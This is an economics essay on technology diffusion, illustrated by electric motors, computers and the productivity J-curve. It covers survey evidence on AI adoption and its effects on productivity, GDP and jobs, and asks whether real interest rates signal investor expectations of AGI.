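New technologies usually spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. Zvi Griliches found this S-shape in 1957 when he studied how farmers in the American Midwest took up hybrid corn, as Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026) recount in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* He described it with a logistic curve. In its simplest form, which ends with everyone adopting, the formula is

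share adopted = 1 / (1 + e^(−*k*(*t* − *m*))),

where *t* is the year, *m* is the year in which adoption reaches 50%, and *k* sets the speed. The share rises fastest at the halfway point, by *k*/4 a year, and it takes about 4.4/*k* years to go from 10% to 90%. Together these give a rule of thumb. If the eventual gain is *G* percent and adoption takes *T* years to go from 10% to 90%, the technology adds about 1.1 × *G*/*T* percentage points a year at its peak.

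The table applies the curve to a technology that eventually raises output by 30%.

| Years after adoption reaches 10% | Gain so far if 10% to 90% takes 30 years | Gain so far if it takes 8 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 3% |
| 4 | 5% | 15% |
| 8 | 8% | 27% |
| 15 | 15% | 30% |
| 30 | 27% | 30% |

At its peak, the slow technology adds output each year equal to about 1.1% of what the economy would produce without it, and the fast one adds about 4.1%. Output has already risen by then, so the growth rate goes up by slightly less, just under 1 point for the slow technology and 3.6 points for the fast one.

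Both economies end up 30% richer, but the fast one adjusts much more abruptly. If a fifth of workers eventually have to change jobs because of the technology, about 7 in every 1,000 workers would have to move in the busiest year in the slow case, and 27 in the fast one. The gains also come sooner in the fast economy, which over the whole period produces extra output worth about three and a half years of its original production.

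The same rule applies to the earlier estimate that free cognitive work would raise output by 60% if the elasticity of substitution is 0.5. If adoption took thirty years, that gain would add at most 2.2 percentage points to annual growth. If it took eight years, the peak would be 8.2 points, still well short of explosive growth. But the rule treats the eventual gain as fixed, and AI may keep improving while it spreads. If the gain available to each adopter doubled from 30% to 60% when half of the economy had adopted, the overall gain in output would rise by 15 points even with no new adopters.

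### Electric motors in factories

The economic historian Paul David's 1990 article "The Dynamo and the Computer" made electrification the standard example of slow adoption. Around 1900, two decades after the invention of the light bulb, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machinery, according to *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, an essay on David's work. By 1929 they supplied about 78%, according to *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine 1983). A logistic curve through those two points takes about thirty years to go from 10% to 90%, which is roughly the pace of the slow technology in the table.

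Productivity growth lagged the adoption of electric motors. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, found that total factor productivity in US manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. The motors' share of factory power rose from just over 50% to almost 80% in that decade, but it had risen almost as fast, by more than two percentage points a year, during the two decades before. If each new motor had brought the same gain, productivity growth would have accelerated well before the First World War.

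The explanation is how factories used their motors. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long iron shafts hung from the ceiling, and leather belts carried the power down to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows beneath the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop a whole room or the entire factory. At first, factory owners replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts. Devine describes a Connecticut textile mill in 1895 where a single motor drove 1,200 looms.

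Later, owners switched to group drive, giving each group of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft. The big change was unit drive, which gave every machine its own motor. Without overhead shafts, factories could be light, single-storey buildings, with machines placed in the order that materials passed through them. Workers could also alter one department without stopping the others. Output per hour in manufacturing rose by 72% between 1919 and 1929, compared with 12% in the previous decade.

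Owners waited because their old factories still worked. A firm with a sound four-storey building full of shafts would have had to abandon it to get the full benefit of unit drive, and for many years that was not profitable. Some older plants kept their line shafts until the 1960s. Electricity also did not become much cheaper until after about 1914, when large regional power stations replaced generators in individual factories.

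Electrification was not the only cause of the surge. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and David and Wright report that industrial wages after 1920 were 50% to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier, which gave employers a strong reason to save labour. Ford's assembly-line methods also spread during the 1920s. British factories electrified later than American ones but had caught up by the end of the 1930s. Even so, productivity growth in British manufacturing rose from 0.6% a year before the war to only 1.9% between 1924 and 1937. David and Wright attribute part of the difference to American high schools, which supplied workers who could easily learn new routines. So a country can adopt a technology quickly and still gain much less from it than the leader did.

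### Computers and the Solow paradox

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that one could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. David argued in a 1990 article that people were looking too early. Computers provided 0.56% of the services that US businesses got from their equipment in 1979, and 13.8% in 1990. David and Wright conclude that computers had spread about as far through the economy by the late 1980s as electric power had through American factories by the start of the 20th century.

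US productivity growth picked up in the late 1990s, which seemed to prove David right. But it slowed again in the mid-2000s, whereas the surge of the 1920s began an era of fast growth that lasted into the 1970s. David and Wright had warned against expecting history to repeat itself. They thought the example of the electric motor showed that it was too soon to be disappointed in computers, but not that a boom was certain or when one would come. The same limit applies to predicting AI's effects from electrification.

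### First use and heavy use

Technologies now reach new countries much sooner than they once did. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2008) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. They estimated when each country adopted a technology from the shape of its usage curve, since use grows fastest in the early years. By their estimates, the United States adopted steam and motor ships, which date from a 1788 patent, in 1813, Argentina in 1868, Japan in 1901 and Nigeria in 1959. The average lag between invention and adoption across all technologies was 47 years, which Comin and Hobijn (2010) revised to 45 in the published version. On average, the lag was 4.3 years shorter for a technology invented ten years later than another.

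Fink and colleagues extended the method to 31 technologies, including recent ones.

| Technology | Year of invention | Average lag before a country adopts it (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 119 |
| Rail freight | 1825 | 75 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
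| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

Part of this decline comes from the method, because data that end in 2023 cannot show a lag of more than 14 years for a technology invented in 2009. The lags also depend on the choice of starting date. Fink and colleagues date solar power from the first silicon cell and electric cars from a General Motors prototype, but 4G from its commercial launch. If they had dated solar power from the first affordable panels, its lag would be far shorter. AI's starting date is also ambiguous, since it could be the release of ChatGPT in 2022 or research in the 1950s.

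People now start using new technologies very quickly. The telegraph and the car took about four decades to reach countries around the world, while ChatGPT had users in virtually every country within days, according to the *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* from WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property.

A country gains little from a technology that few people there use. Comin and Mestieri (2018), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?*, found that poor countries had been catching up with rich ones in how soon they adopted new technologies but falling further behind in how widely they used them. They estimate that these two trends account for 80% of the widening income gap between rich and poor countries since 1820. Fink and colleagues estimate that developing countries use technologies 53% as intensively as advanced economies, on average. Mobile networks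 are an exception, and developing countries are ahead in 4G use.

The logistic curve suits the share of people who have adopted a technology, which cannot exceed 100%. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that the curve does not fit measures of how intensively people use a technology. A household counts as an electricity user from its first light bulb, for instance, but may go on adding appliances for decades.

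The formula at the start of this section should therefore use the share of work done with the technology, which can be far below the share of firms that have it. If 80% of firms use AI, but only for a tenth of the work it could help with, the economy has 8% of the eventual gain. If the eventual gain is 30%, the gain so far is 2.4%, even though a survey of firms would suggest that adoption was nearly complete.

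### The productivity J-curve

Reorganising a firm takes staff time away from producing goods and services. Official statistics count a new machine as investment, but they mostly leave out the value of a retrained workforce or a better procedure. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, show that this omission makes measured productivity too low in a technology's early years and can make it too high later.

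Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each produce one unit of goods a year. For two years, ten of them stop producing to redesign the firm's work around a new technology and train the others. In the third year, the ten return to production, and the new system raises the firm's output to 112 units.

| | Goods produced | Measured productivity | Productivity with the reorganisation counted |
|---|---|---|---|
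| Before | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Years 1 and 2 | 90 | 90 | 100 |
| Year 3 | 112 | 112 | 107 |

In the first two years, statisticians see 100 workers making 90 units and record a 10% fall in productivity. They miss the ten units' worth of work that went into the new system each year. By the third year, the firm has an asset that took 20 units' worth of work to build. If it must earn 25% a year to cover its loss of value and a normal return, five of the 12 extra units are a return on that investment. The other seven are a true gain in productivity, but statisticians count all 12 as a gain. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs above its true level, roughly in the shape of a J.

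Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the model to US data on computer hardware and software. After they counted the hidden investment, total factor productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official figure. This explains part of the Solow paradox as measurement error. The dip is still a real loss, because the firm in the example has fewer goods to sell for two years. A useless technology would also produce a dip if firms spent time trying to make it work, so low productivity today is not evidence of a boom to come.

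Firms' intangible investment in AI, such as reorganising work, could be very large. Erik Brynjolfsson argues that firms typically invest $9 or $10 in intangibles for every dollar they spend on tangible technology, as Wells (2026) reports in *Will AI Investments Pay Off?* Big technology companies expected to spend at least $650 billion on AI in 2026. Nine times that is almost $6 trillion, or nearly a fifth of US annual output. Firms could hardly divert that much work in one year without sales of everything else collapsing. Either they will spread the reorganisation over many years and countries, or the ratio from earlier technologies does not apply to data centres.

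Brynjolfsson suggested in February 2026 that the payoff from AI might already be starting, based on his estimate that US productivity had grown by 2.7% in 2025. The official figure, published in March, was 2.2%. A single year's growth is weak evidence either way, because productivity also rises and falls for reasons unrelated to AI.

### Does AI resemble the electric motor?

Many firms first use AI much as factory owners first used electric motors, when they replaced the steam engine but kept the shafts it had driven. If a law firm gives its staff a chatbot but keeps the same steps, deadlines and approvals, its lawyers may write faster while its cases take as long as before.

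AI reaches users more easily than electric power did. Factories had to wait for power stations and transmission lines, while most offices already have the computers and internet connections they need. AI companies still have to build data centres and find electricity for them, but their customers don't. Easier access mainly lets businesses start using AI sooner. In American factories, productivity surged after electric motors already supplied half of the power, so faster delivery of electricity would have removed only part of the delay.

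AI companies have also cut the price of a given level of ability many times over within a few years. Cheap electricity sped up the spread of motors, and cheap AI should speed up adoption wherever cost is the obstacle. But if a firm spends $9 on reorganisation for every dollar on technology, halving the price of the technology reduces the total cost by only 5%. Rapid improvement may even delay adoption, because a firm has reason to put off an expensive redesign that next year's model could make obsolete.

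The most important difference is that AI, unlike a motor, might do some of the installing and reorganising itself. Suppose installation and learning account for 12 of the thirty years in the slow example, and old buildings, contracts and regulations account for the other 18. If AI cut those 12 years by nine-tenths, adoption would still take about 19 years to go from 10% to 90%, and the peak addition to growth would rise from 1.1 points a year to 1.7. The peak would reach the fast example's 4.1 points only if AI also shortened the other delays, or if new firms without old buildings and contracts took over much of the market.

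Electrification sped up in the 1920s partly because labour was becoming scarce and expensive, which gave employers a reason to redesign their factories. AI could weaken this incentive by lowering wages, as it does in some of Korinek and Suh's simulations. Firms that had not yet adopted AI would then save less by replacing workers, and the last part of the S-curve could take longer than the first.

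## How far has AI spread, and does it show in economic statistics?

How far AI has moved along the S-curve depends on whether one counts users or hours of use. Most working-age Americans use generative AI, which produces text, code or images, but it takes up only about one working hour in twenty.

| Measure | Latest figure | Date |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's weekly users, worldwide | 1.2 billion | September 2026 |
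| Americans aged 18–64 who use generative AI | 60.8% | August 2026 |
| US workers who use it for their job | 40.5% | August 2026 |
| US workers who used it for their job in the past week | 39.2% | Second quarter of 2026 |
| US work hours spent using it | 5.3% | August 2026 |
| US work hours it saves | 2.1% | August 2026 |
| US workers for whom AI now does most or all of a task that they or their team used to give to someone else | 20% | July 2026 |

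### People, workers and hours

The worldwide user count in OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) equals about one in seven people. Someone who asked for a recipe counts the same as a programmer who ran AI agents all week, so the figure shows little about how much people use AI for work.

Most of the US figures come from the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, who have surveyed working-age adults since August 2024 and publish the results in Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*. The weekly figure, from the same survey, appears in the St. Louis Fed's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, and was 28.2% in the third quarter of 2024. (The St. Louis Fed is a regional branch of the US central bank.)

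A government survey had nearly the same result. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports that 55% of workers had used AI on the job by March 2026. Of those, 70% had used it in the past week, which is 38.5% of all workers.

Use at work may have stopped growing for now. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist 2026) reported the tracker's figures for May as 45.2% of workers and 6.3% of hours, both higher than in August. The published series is not seasonally adjusted, so summer holidays may explain part of the decline. Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* reports that, in a different survey, the share of adults using AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March to 19% in August, including use outside work. But the Pew Research Center (2026) had already found in February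 that roughly a quarter of adults used chatbots daily. Because surveys differ this much, changes within one survey are more informative than levels, though a single quarter's change is weak evidence.

Use is also limited within most occupations. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, St. Louis Fed, 2026) describes adoption as "widespread but shallow": in more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI, but fewer than 3% of tasks are done with AI by at least half of the people who do them. Two people doing almost the same job often differ in whether they use it at all. Adoption is lower in other rich countries than in the United States. In early 2026, 43.0% of US workers used AI for their jobs, while the St. Louis Fed put the share at 36.3% in Britain and 25.6% in Italy.

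Workers rarely hand a whole task to AI. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) reports a survey of 1,106 workers about ten common tasks. Among people who design software, 57% used AI for it, but only 10% let AI do all or nearly all of the work. For every other task, the share letting AI do that much was below 7%. Workers used two-thirds of AI's output with minor edits or none. About one in six AI-assisted tasks took longer than before.

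Anthropic's Economic Index instead sorts people's conversations with its Claude models by the work task they involve. Wells reports that Anthropic, in a study published in March 2026, estimated that Claude could currently do 33% of the tasks in computer and mathematical occupations and might eventually do 94%. Conversation records show what people did rather than what they remember doing, but they cover only one company's customers and don't show how many workers never use AI. Bick and colleagues add that methods based on such records tend to sort conversations into generic activities that many occupations share, which makes it hard to tell which occupations' work AI is doing.

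### Why estimates for firms differ so much

The Census Bureau asks a large sample of US employers every two weeks whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. The question at first covered only AI used "in producing goods or services", and the share answering yes rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% by late 2025. In November 2025 the bureau extended the question to any business function, and the share jumped to 17.3%. It had reached 24.6% by early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

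Later that month the bureau changed the question again, to ask about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) traces the change to a presidential order. The new wording seems to have confused few people, since the next two results were 24.2% and 25.0%. Both are slightly higher than businesses had predicted. Between December and May, 20% to 23% of them expected to be using AI within six months, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

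Other sources give much higher numbers. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), a survey for the consultancy McKinsey, found that nearly nine in ten organisations regularly use AI. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) reports that 55.9% of the businesses in the records of Ramp, which handles company spending, paid for an AI product in September.

| Estimate | Share using AI | What it covers |
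|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, early October 2026 | 24.6% | US employers, each counting once |
| Census Bureau, weighted by employment, winter 2025–26 | 32% | The same survey, with a firm of 500 counting 100 times as much as a firm of five |
| Ramp, September 2026 | 55.9% | Businesses in Ramp's payment records |
| Atlanta Fed, November 2025 | 78% | US executives, weighted by employment |
| McKinsey, May and June 2026 | Nearly 90% | 1,719 people in 97 countries, over a third at organisations with revenue above $1 billion |

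Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, thinks most of the gap between surveys comes from which firms each one reaches and how it weights them. Companies with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of US firms but employ 56% of workers. They are also the most likely to use AI, at 40.7% in the latest Census figures, compared with 23.3% of firms with fewer than five employees.

But weighting cannot account for most of the difference. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, weighted the bureau's answers by employment, which raised the share from 18% to 32%. The Atlanta Fed's employment-weighted figure from about the same time was 78%. The remaining 46 points must come from who answered and what they thought counted as use. Allen points out that the Census question was originally meant to measure significant use, and that businesses may still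 read it that way. Senior executives, meanwhile, may feel pressure to report that their firms use AI.

These figures don't measure how much of a firm's work involves AI, which matters more for output. In the Census working paper, 57% of the firms that used AI used it in three or fewer business functions. Yotzov and colleagues found that 69% of the firms in their four-country survey used AI, but the executives they questioned used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

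### What AI-written code shows about output

AI has spread furthest in software. In a securities filing that Infobae reported in October 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. Anthropic also estimated, using ratings from its own models, that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

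These figures measure activity, but companies sell working products, and code is only one of the things that go into them. Suppose an engineer spends 40% of her time writing code and the rest deciding what to build, checking it and dealing with users. If AI wrote all of her code instantly, she could finish about 1.7 times as many projects (1/0.6), even if each contained 45 times as much code. As in the bottleneck argument, the work that AI didn't speed up would limit her output. She would finish fewer projects than that if the extra code took longer to check, and more if AI took over the checking too.

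AI also changes what code people ask for, because it makes code easier to produce. An engineer may ask for five versions and keep one, or ask for tests and small tools that nobody would have paid for before. Some of this code is valuable, but a line count doesn't measure its value. The share of code that AI writes is even less informative, because it can approach 100% whether the company's output triples or stays the same. The research figure is closer to a measure of useful work, although the company and its models both did the work and graded it.

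Anthropic is also unusual. In the McKinsey survey, about two in ten organisations, and 31% of the largest, were using coding agents widely. Nearly a third of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying some software because it could build its own. In those cases AI has replaced a purchase, which is firmer evidence of output than the amount of code. But the software supplier loses the sale, so the economy gains less than the customer saves.

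### Experiments and firm surveys

Controlled studies have found large gains from AI on particular tasks. In 2023 Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang asked 453 college-educated people to do writing tasks of the kind their occupations require, and let a random half use ChatGPT. Wells reports that the group with ChatGPT took 40% less time on average and that the quality of their work was 18% higher.

Field studies have mostly found smaller gains. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) followed 5,172 customer-service agents as their company introduced an AI assistant in stages. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour, and novices gained the most. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui and colleagues) combined three randomised trials covering 4,867 programmers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. Using a coding assistant raised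 the number of completed tasks by 26%. The trials counted a task as complete when the programmer submitted a batch of code, so this result also partly measures activity.

In early 2025, METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. METR randomly chose the tasks for which they could use AI. They took 19% longer when AI was allowed, yet afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved greatly since, so the slowdown no longer applies. The programmers' misjudgement matters more now, because nearly all national figures on time saved rely on workers' own reports.

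Few firms report that AI has raised their productivity. Nine in ten executives in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues said that AI had not affected their firm's productivity over the previous three years. Most of the American finance chiefs asked at the end of 2025 also reported little or no increase over the past year. These answers are compatible with the experiments, because a 30% saving on a tenth of a firm's work is a 3% saving overall, which a manager could easily miss. Workers may also spend the time they save on better work or longer breaks.

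In a summer 2026 survey of 38,375 adults, only 9% of workers said that AI saved them eight or more hours a week, but they accounted for more than half of all the hours saved (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026, *AI and Time at Work*). The answers imply that AI saves at least 2.5% of a 38-hour week, averaged over all workers, compared with the tracker's 2.1%. The tracker may miss some of the largest savings because the highest answer it offers is "more than 4" hours (Bick, Blandin and Deming, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*).

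### Is AI raising official productivity?

US productivity grew 2.2% in 2025 and 2.4% over the latest year, faster than the previous decade's average of about 1.4% but close to the average since 1947.

Surveys can be used to roughly estimate AI's contribution to productivity growth. In Bick and colleagues' series, the share of work hours saved by AI rose by about 0.6 percentage points during 2025 and by about 0.35 points over the year to August 2026. If workers turned every hour saved into extra output, AI would account for roughly a quarter of productivity growth in 2025 and a seventh in the latest year. Productivity grew slightly faster in the latest year even though AI's possible contribution was smaller, so other causes must have changed total growth by at least as much as AI did.

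Comparing industries avoids some of this noise. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, found that industries with more AI use had faster productivity growth in recent years, by a similar amount in Europe and the United States. They do not claim that AI caused the faster growth. Industries such as software and finance could have been growing faster anyway, and firms that are doing well have more money to spend on new tools.

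### Growth from building data centres

AI can also add to GDP before anyone uses it, because data centres cost a great deal to build. GDP is the value of what a country produces, and statisticians calculate it as

GDP = consumption + investment + government purchases + exports − imports.

If a company builds a data centre in Texas for $10 billion, and $6 billion of that pays for servers from abroad, investment rises by $10 billion and imports rise by $6 billion. GDP rises by the other $4 billion, which pays American builders, electricians and suppliers. Statisticians subtract the imported servers because investment already includes them, so the subtraction does not mean that the servers reduce American output.

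Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) explain in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* that the import share is so high because American firms such as Nvidia design most AI chips but have them made in Taiwan and South Korea, and many of the servers are assembled in Asia and Mexico. US investment in computers and related equipment grew at annual rates of 104%, 62% and 46% in the first three quarters of 2025, but its contribution to GDP growth is much smaller once imports are subtracted.

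This accounting explains much of the disagreement about how much AI was supporting the economy. Wells repeats a widely quoted figure that AI investment made up nearly 92% of US growth in the first half of 2025. Edwards (2026) reports in *Without AI spending, U.S. corporate investment in equipment would be negative* that the forecasting firm Pantheon Macroeconomics attributed only 0.3 of the 2.5 percentage points of growth in the first three quarters, or about 12%, to AI-related sectors. The higher figure covers a shorter period and probably counts imported equipment in full. Statistics on technology investment also include ordinary software, which has little to do with AI.

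Data-centre construction adds to GDP growth only while spending on it is increasing. The largest builders expected to spend roughly 2% of US GDP in 2026. If they spent the same share the next year, their spending would grow only as fast as the economy and would not raise the growth rate. If they raised that share to 3% and imported 60% of the extra equipment, they would add about 0.4 percentage points to growth. Pantheon thinks that rising technology shares have also stimulated the economy indirectly, by encouraging wealthy households to spend more. None of this shows whether AI makes anyone more productive, because a data centre adds just as much to GDP while it is being built even if it later stands empty.

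Carpinelli and colleagues calculate that the services sold by new AI data centres could soon add about as much to GDP as the investment in them has. That holds for services sold to households or abroad. But when a US law firm buys $1 million of AI services, statisticians add $1 million to the AI company's output and subtract the same amount from the law firm's, because the services are one of its costs. GDP rises only if the firm can then do more work, or if the people and money it no longer needs produce something elsewhere.

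### Employment

Few employers think AI has changed how many people they employ. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports results from a Census Bureau survey that asked businesses about the previous six months. Between November 2025 and February 2026, 2.3% said AI had increased their employment, 2.0% said it had reduced it, and 95.7% reported no change. The answers were almost the same two years earlier.

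Only 18% of those businesses used AI. If all the headcount changes were at these firms, then nearly a quarter of them changed their headcount, with about as many increases as decreases. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that cuts were more common at firms that used AI in many business functions. It found no significant link between job losses and workers' use of AI for their own tasks after controlling for the firm's wider use.

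The clearest signs of harm are among young people. *No Widespread Displacement...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. A November 2025 version put the relative decline at 16%. Hosseini and Lichtinger studied the résumés of 62 million US workers and found that junior employment dropped sharply at firms that adopted AI, while senior employment barely changed. The firms had slowed hiring rather than laid people off, which would explain why so few firms told the Census Bureau that AI had reduced employment.

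Evidence from other countries is mixed. The Banque de France reported in October 2026 that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, Head Topics reported in November. Youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests a cause other than AI. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, while central banks were raising interest rates sharply, and higher rates tend to hurt new recruits first. Comparing exposed jobs with others removes only the part of that effect common to all jobs, and technology companies, which employ many exposed workers, had just hired unusually fast.

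Even the most worrying of these results is a change in who gets hired. *Mind the Gap* found no clear link between an industry's use of AI and its total employment. Goldman Sachs estimated that AI led American firms to lay off 5,000 to 10,000 people a month in 2025. In total, American employers lay off well over a million people a month.

### Slow spread, an early J-curve or a small effect?

If slow spread explains the modest statistics, AI should save a lot of time on the work people use it for, but that work should be a small share of the economy's total. The survey figures fit this. Workers use AI for 5.3% of their hours and save time equal to another 2.1%, so the same work would have taken 7.4% of their hours without AI. That is a saving of about 28%, almost the same as the 27% saving on labour that Acemoglu took from early experiments. If people used AI for 30% of their hours and saved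 time at the same rate, they would save about 12% of all hours.

People probably began by using AI for the tasks that suit it best, so the remaining tasks may offer less. The time saved per hour of use has changed little since 2024, although the models have improved greatly. Both points suggest a small effect, but the survey measures very large savings poorly.

A J-curve would produce the same weak productivity figures, because firms would be spending time on reorganisation that statisticians don't count as investment. Testing for one would require data on how many hours staff spend redesigning their work around AI, which no official survey collects. Few firms use AI in more than three functions, which suggests that most have barely begun to reorganise. If so, the uncounted investment is still small and can't be lowering measured productivity by much.

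The usage data cover only two years, which is too short to establish how fast AI is being adopted. The share of work hours spent using AI was about 4.1% in the third quarter of 2024 and 6.3% in the second quarter of 2026. A logistic curve through those two points, assuming that AI is eventually used in all work, takes about 17 years to rise from 10% to 90%. If the second point is replaced with the 5.3% recorded in August 2026, the rise takes about 33 years, which is slower than the spread of electric motors through American factories.

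## Do interest rates show that investors expect AGI?

Long-term bond yields depend on what investors expect of the economy decades ahead, whereas figures on hours, output and jobs describe what AI has done so far. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023), which expands their essay *AGI and the EMH*, argues that long-term real interest rates are therefore a promising guide to how soon transformative AI will arrive. The paper's main claim is that the prospect of AGI would raise real rates whether people expected it to make them rich or to kill them.

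### Why people who expect wealth or death save less

A nurse who earns $50,000 a year and learns that she will earn $500,000 in ten years has little reason to save and good reason to borrow, because an extra $1,000 would help her more now than it will then. If everybody expects to be ten times richer, more people want to borrow and fewer want to lend, so interest rates rise until borrowing and lending match. People who expect AI to kill everyone within ten years also have little reason to save, so fear of extinction also reduces lending and pushes rates up.

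Economists summarise this reasoning in the Ramsey rule:

*r* = *ρ* + *δ* + *θg*

Here *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is impatience (how much less people value a pleasure because it comes a year later), *δ* is the yearly risk of death, and *g* is the yearly growth of consumption. *θ* measures how strongly people dislike spending much more in some years than in others. When *θ* is 1, a case economists call log utility, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who spends twice as much.

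The table applies the rule with impatience of 1% a year.

| Expected growth | Yearly risk of extinction | Real rate if *θ* = 0.5 | Real rate if *θ* = 1 | Real rate if *θ* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0% | 2% | 3% | 5% |
| 5% | 0% | 3.5% | 6% | 11% |
| 30% | 0% | 16% | 31% | 61% |
| 2% | 5% | 7% | 8% | 10% |

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish use log utility in their main illustration, where a jump in growth from 2% to 30% raises the real rate from 3% to 31%. They found no real rate above 5% in the historical data they collected for their original essay.

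### Do real rates follow expected growth?

Chow and colleagues tested the part of the rule about growth using inflation-protected bonds, whose yields are already real. They compared ten-year yields in different countries, minus an allowance for default risk, with professional forecasts of growth over the same ten years. When forecasters expected one percentage point more growth, real yields were about 0.6 points higher. The difference was only about 0.2 points in a larger sample from 89 countries, for which they had to estimate real yields by subtracting forecast inflation from ordinary yields.

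They trust comparisons of changes in yields with changes in growth forecasts more, because their estimates of the level of real rates are imprecise. When expected growth rose by one percentage point, real yields rose by about half a point on average, with estimates ranging from 0.2 to 1. If the same relationship held for AGI, 30% growth would mean a real rate of about 17% instead of 31%, which is still far above any rate in the data.

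It is far from certain that this result holds for AGI. To limit noise, Chow and colleagues dropped cases in which forecasters changed their growth forecast by more than half a percentage point between surveys, so applying the result to AGI means extrapolating from small revisions to a jump of 28 percentage points. Growth forecasts also explained no more than a tenth of the changes in yields. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) lists several earlier studies that found a modest or even negative link between growth and real rates, though these used shorter-term rates or other measures of inflation.

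Real yields have also tended to be higher before periods of faster growth in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. These periods overlap, so the evidence is weaker than the number of data points suggests. At the twenty-year horizon, the US data contain only four starting years, 1999 to 2002. Chow and colleagues fitted a line to the ten-year data and used it to forecast growth, while warning that this took the results "far too seriously". From real yields at the end of 2022, they forecast average growth over the next ten years of 2.6% in the US, where the yield was 1.6%, and 0.7% in Britain, where it was −0.2%.

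The US ten-year real yield was 2.93% on 3 December 2026, according to Yicai's *美债价格在非农前夜冲高回落* (2026). On the same line, that yield would correspond to growth of about 4%, the pace of the late-1990s boom. The median economist in the survey by Karger and colleagues forecast 2.5%. Either bond investors are more optimistic than economists, or something other than growth has pushed yields up.

Studies of individuals support the idea that people invest less in a future they may not see. When a new AIDS treatment reached parts of Malawi and people there could expect to live longer, they saved more and spent more on education. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to about 60 years, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These studies don't show how much interest rates would rise if everyone faced the same risk. The effect on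 saving could be larger in that case, because someone who expects only her own life to be cut short may still save for her children.

A person who fears extinction should save less than someone who expects to live, because she can enjoy money today for certain, but money in ten years only if she is alive. She would still be unwise to spend everything, because she may survive and need savings.

### How much would a chance of AGI add?

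Few investors are certain that AGI is coming, so a more useful calculation assigns it a probability. Suppose that without AGI, consumption grows by 2% a year and the real rate is 3% at every maturity. With probability *p*, AGI raises growth to 30% a year starting ten years from now and lasting for twenty years. Utility is logarithmic, and growth and interest compound continuously.

Without AGI, a promise of $100 in thirty years, adjusted for inflation, is worth about $41 today. If AGI is certain, the promise is worth 15 cents, because its owner will be nearly 500 times as rich by then and $100 will mean almost nothing to her. An investor who gives AGI a 20% chance will therefore pay about 80% of $41, or $33. The price has fallen by a fifth. Spread over thirty years, that adds only 0.7 percentage points to the bond's annual return. Unless *p* is close to 1,

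rise in the thirty-year real yield ≈ −ln(1 − *p*) / 30.

| Chance of AGI | Price of $100 due in thirty years | Thirty-year real yield | Rise in yield (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $40.66 | 3.0% | – |
| 10% | $36.61 | 3.4% | 0.4 |
| 20% | $32.56 | 3.7% | 0.7 |
| 40% | $24.46 | 4.7% | 1.7 |
| 50% | $20.40 | 5.3% | 2.3 |
| 80% | $8.25 | 8.3% | 5.3 |
| 100% | $0.15 | 21.7% | 18.7 |

As investors come to think AGI is more likely, the bond's yield rises slowly at first because its price mostly reflects the outcome in which AGI does not arrive and the bond is still worth having. Real yields would reach 20% or 30% only if investors were nearly certain that AGI would arrive. A one-in-five chance would raise real yields by less than they often move within a year for ordinary reasons.

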